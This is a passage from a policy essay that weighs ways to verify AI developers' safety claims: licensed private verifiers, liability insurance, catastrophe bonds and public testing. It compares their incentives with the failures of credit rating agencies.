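This approach could start soon, and an oversight body could inspect auditors' work without waiting for a disaster. An inspector at S&P in 2005 could have discovered that no one was checking loan files. Inspection would be useful even if failures were rare and the first one was very large. But it would not catch a mistake that inspectors and auditors shared, and an auditor who wanted to be rehired could still be lenient on questions of judgment.

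#### Licensed private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that private regulators compete for developers' business. The government would set the required outcomes and license only regulators that could show they achieved them. The best argument for this is that competition could encourage invention. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) points out that controlling AI systems requires "novel methods that largely do not yet exist".

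Legislators have taken up versions of the idea. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would establish licensed "independent verification organizations", according to Fortune (2026). Connecticut has created a pilot program for up to five of them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* defends the model on the grounds that it separates the builder, the tester and the standard-setter.

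*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of this kind. Developers in the model behave safely when they see that a verifier is careful, so a careful verifier who is paid only for catching unsafe developers earns nothing. The paper recommends that the government pay every verifier except those it finds have missed unsafe behavior.

That works only if misses come to light. In a simplified version, suppose a careless verifier always misses something. Let *g* be the government's payment, *c* the extra cost of careful work and *q* the chance that the government discovers the miss. Being careful pays if

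*qg* > *c*

The payment has to be more than twice the extra cost if *q* is 50%, and more than 100 times the extra cost if *q* is 1%. For rare failures, the government would have to look for misses itself by retesting products that verifiers had approved.

#### Mandatory liability insurance

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers could shop for lenient verifiers, as issuers shopped for ratings. Weil, a fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would have to pay the resulting claims, so it would have a strong reason to assess the risk accurately. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began in 1894, backed by fire insurers who needed honest assessments.

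The argument is strong for moderate, fairly frequent losses but much weaker if the first loss is larger than the insurer can pay. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a failure that does $100 billion of harm, and the insurer can pay at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million, so its premium needs to reflect just 1% of that expected harm.

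Weil accepts that premiums would not reflect extreme risks, and favors keeping those risks under public oversight. Developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as US nuclear operators do.

Insurers can misjudge risks even when they must pay for the losses. AIG, MBIA and Ambac, for example, had their own money at stake when they guaranteed CDOs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurers reduced harm and others in which they failed to.

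Insurers may also refuse to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of AI exclusions. It recommends an incident database to give insurers the data they lack on how often losses happen, and a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that occur together.

Catastrophe bonds could raise more money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which investors put up collateral in advance, receive regular payments from the developer, and lose the collateral if a defined catastrophe occurs. Pricing such a bond would require estimating the chance of an event that has never happened, which is the problem the rating agencies had.

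#### Public testing

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where potential harm to outsiders was high, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to check, as in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation safety. The paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, particularly those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could handle most reviews of companies' governance and security, under public oversight.

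Government testers do not need a developer to hire them again, and they can have legal powers and security clearances that private firms lack. These advantages do not depend on an earlier failure, which makes public testing the strongest of the four proposals for rare catastrophes. But the comparison of nine systems did not measure how well they worked. Governments can also share the industry's mistakes, as US bank regulators did when they tied capital requirements for mortgage bonds to ratings.

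Staffing is another obstacle. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of auditors, and a legislature may cut their budget after several quiet years. The government could manage with fewer auditors by concentrating on flaws that many products share. For example, a public team could test the model that Mason shares with 24 other products. A private certifier, assigned at random and paid from an industry levy, could do the remaining checks for Mason's certificate.
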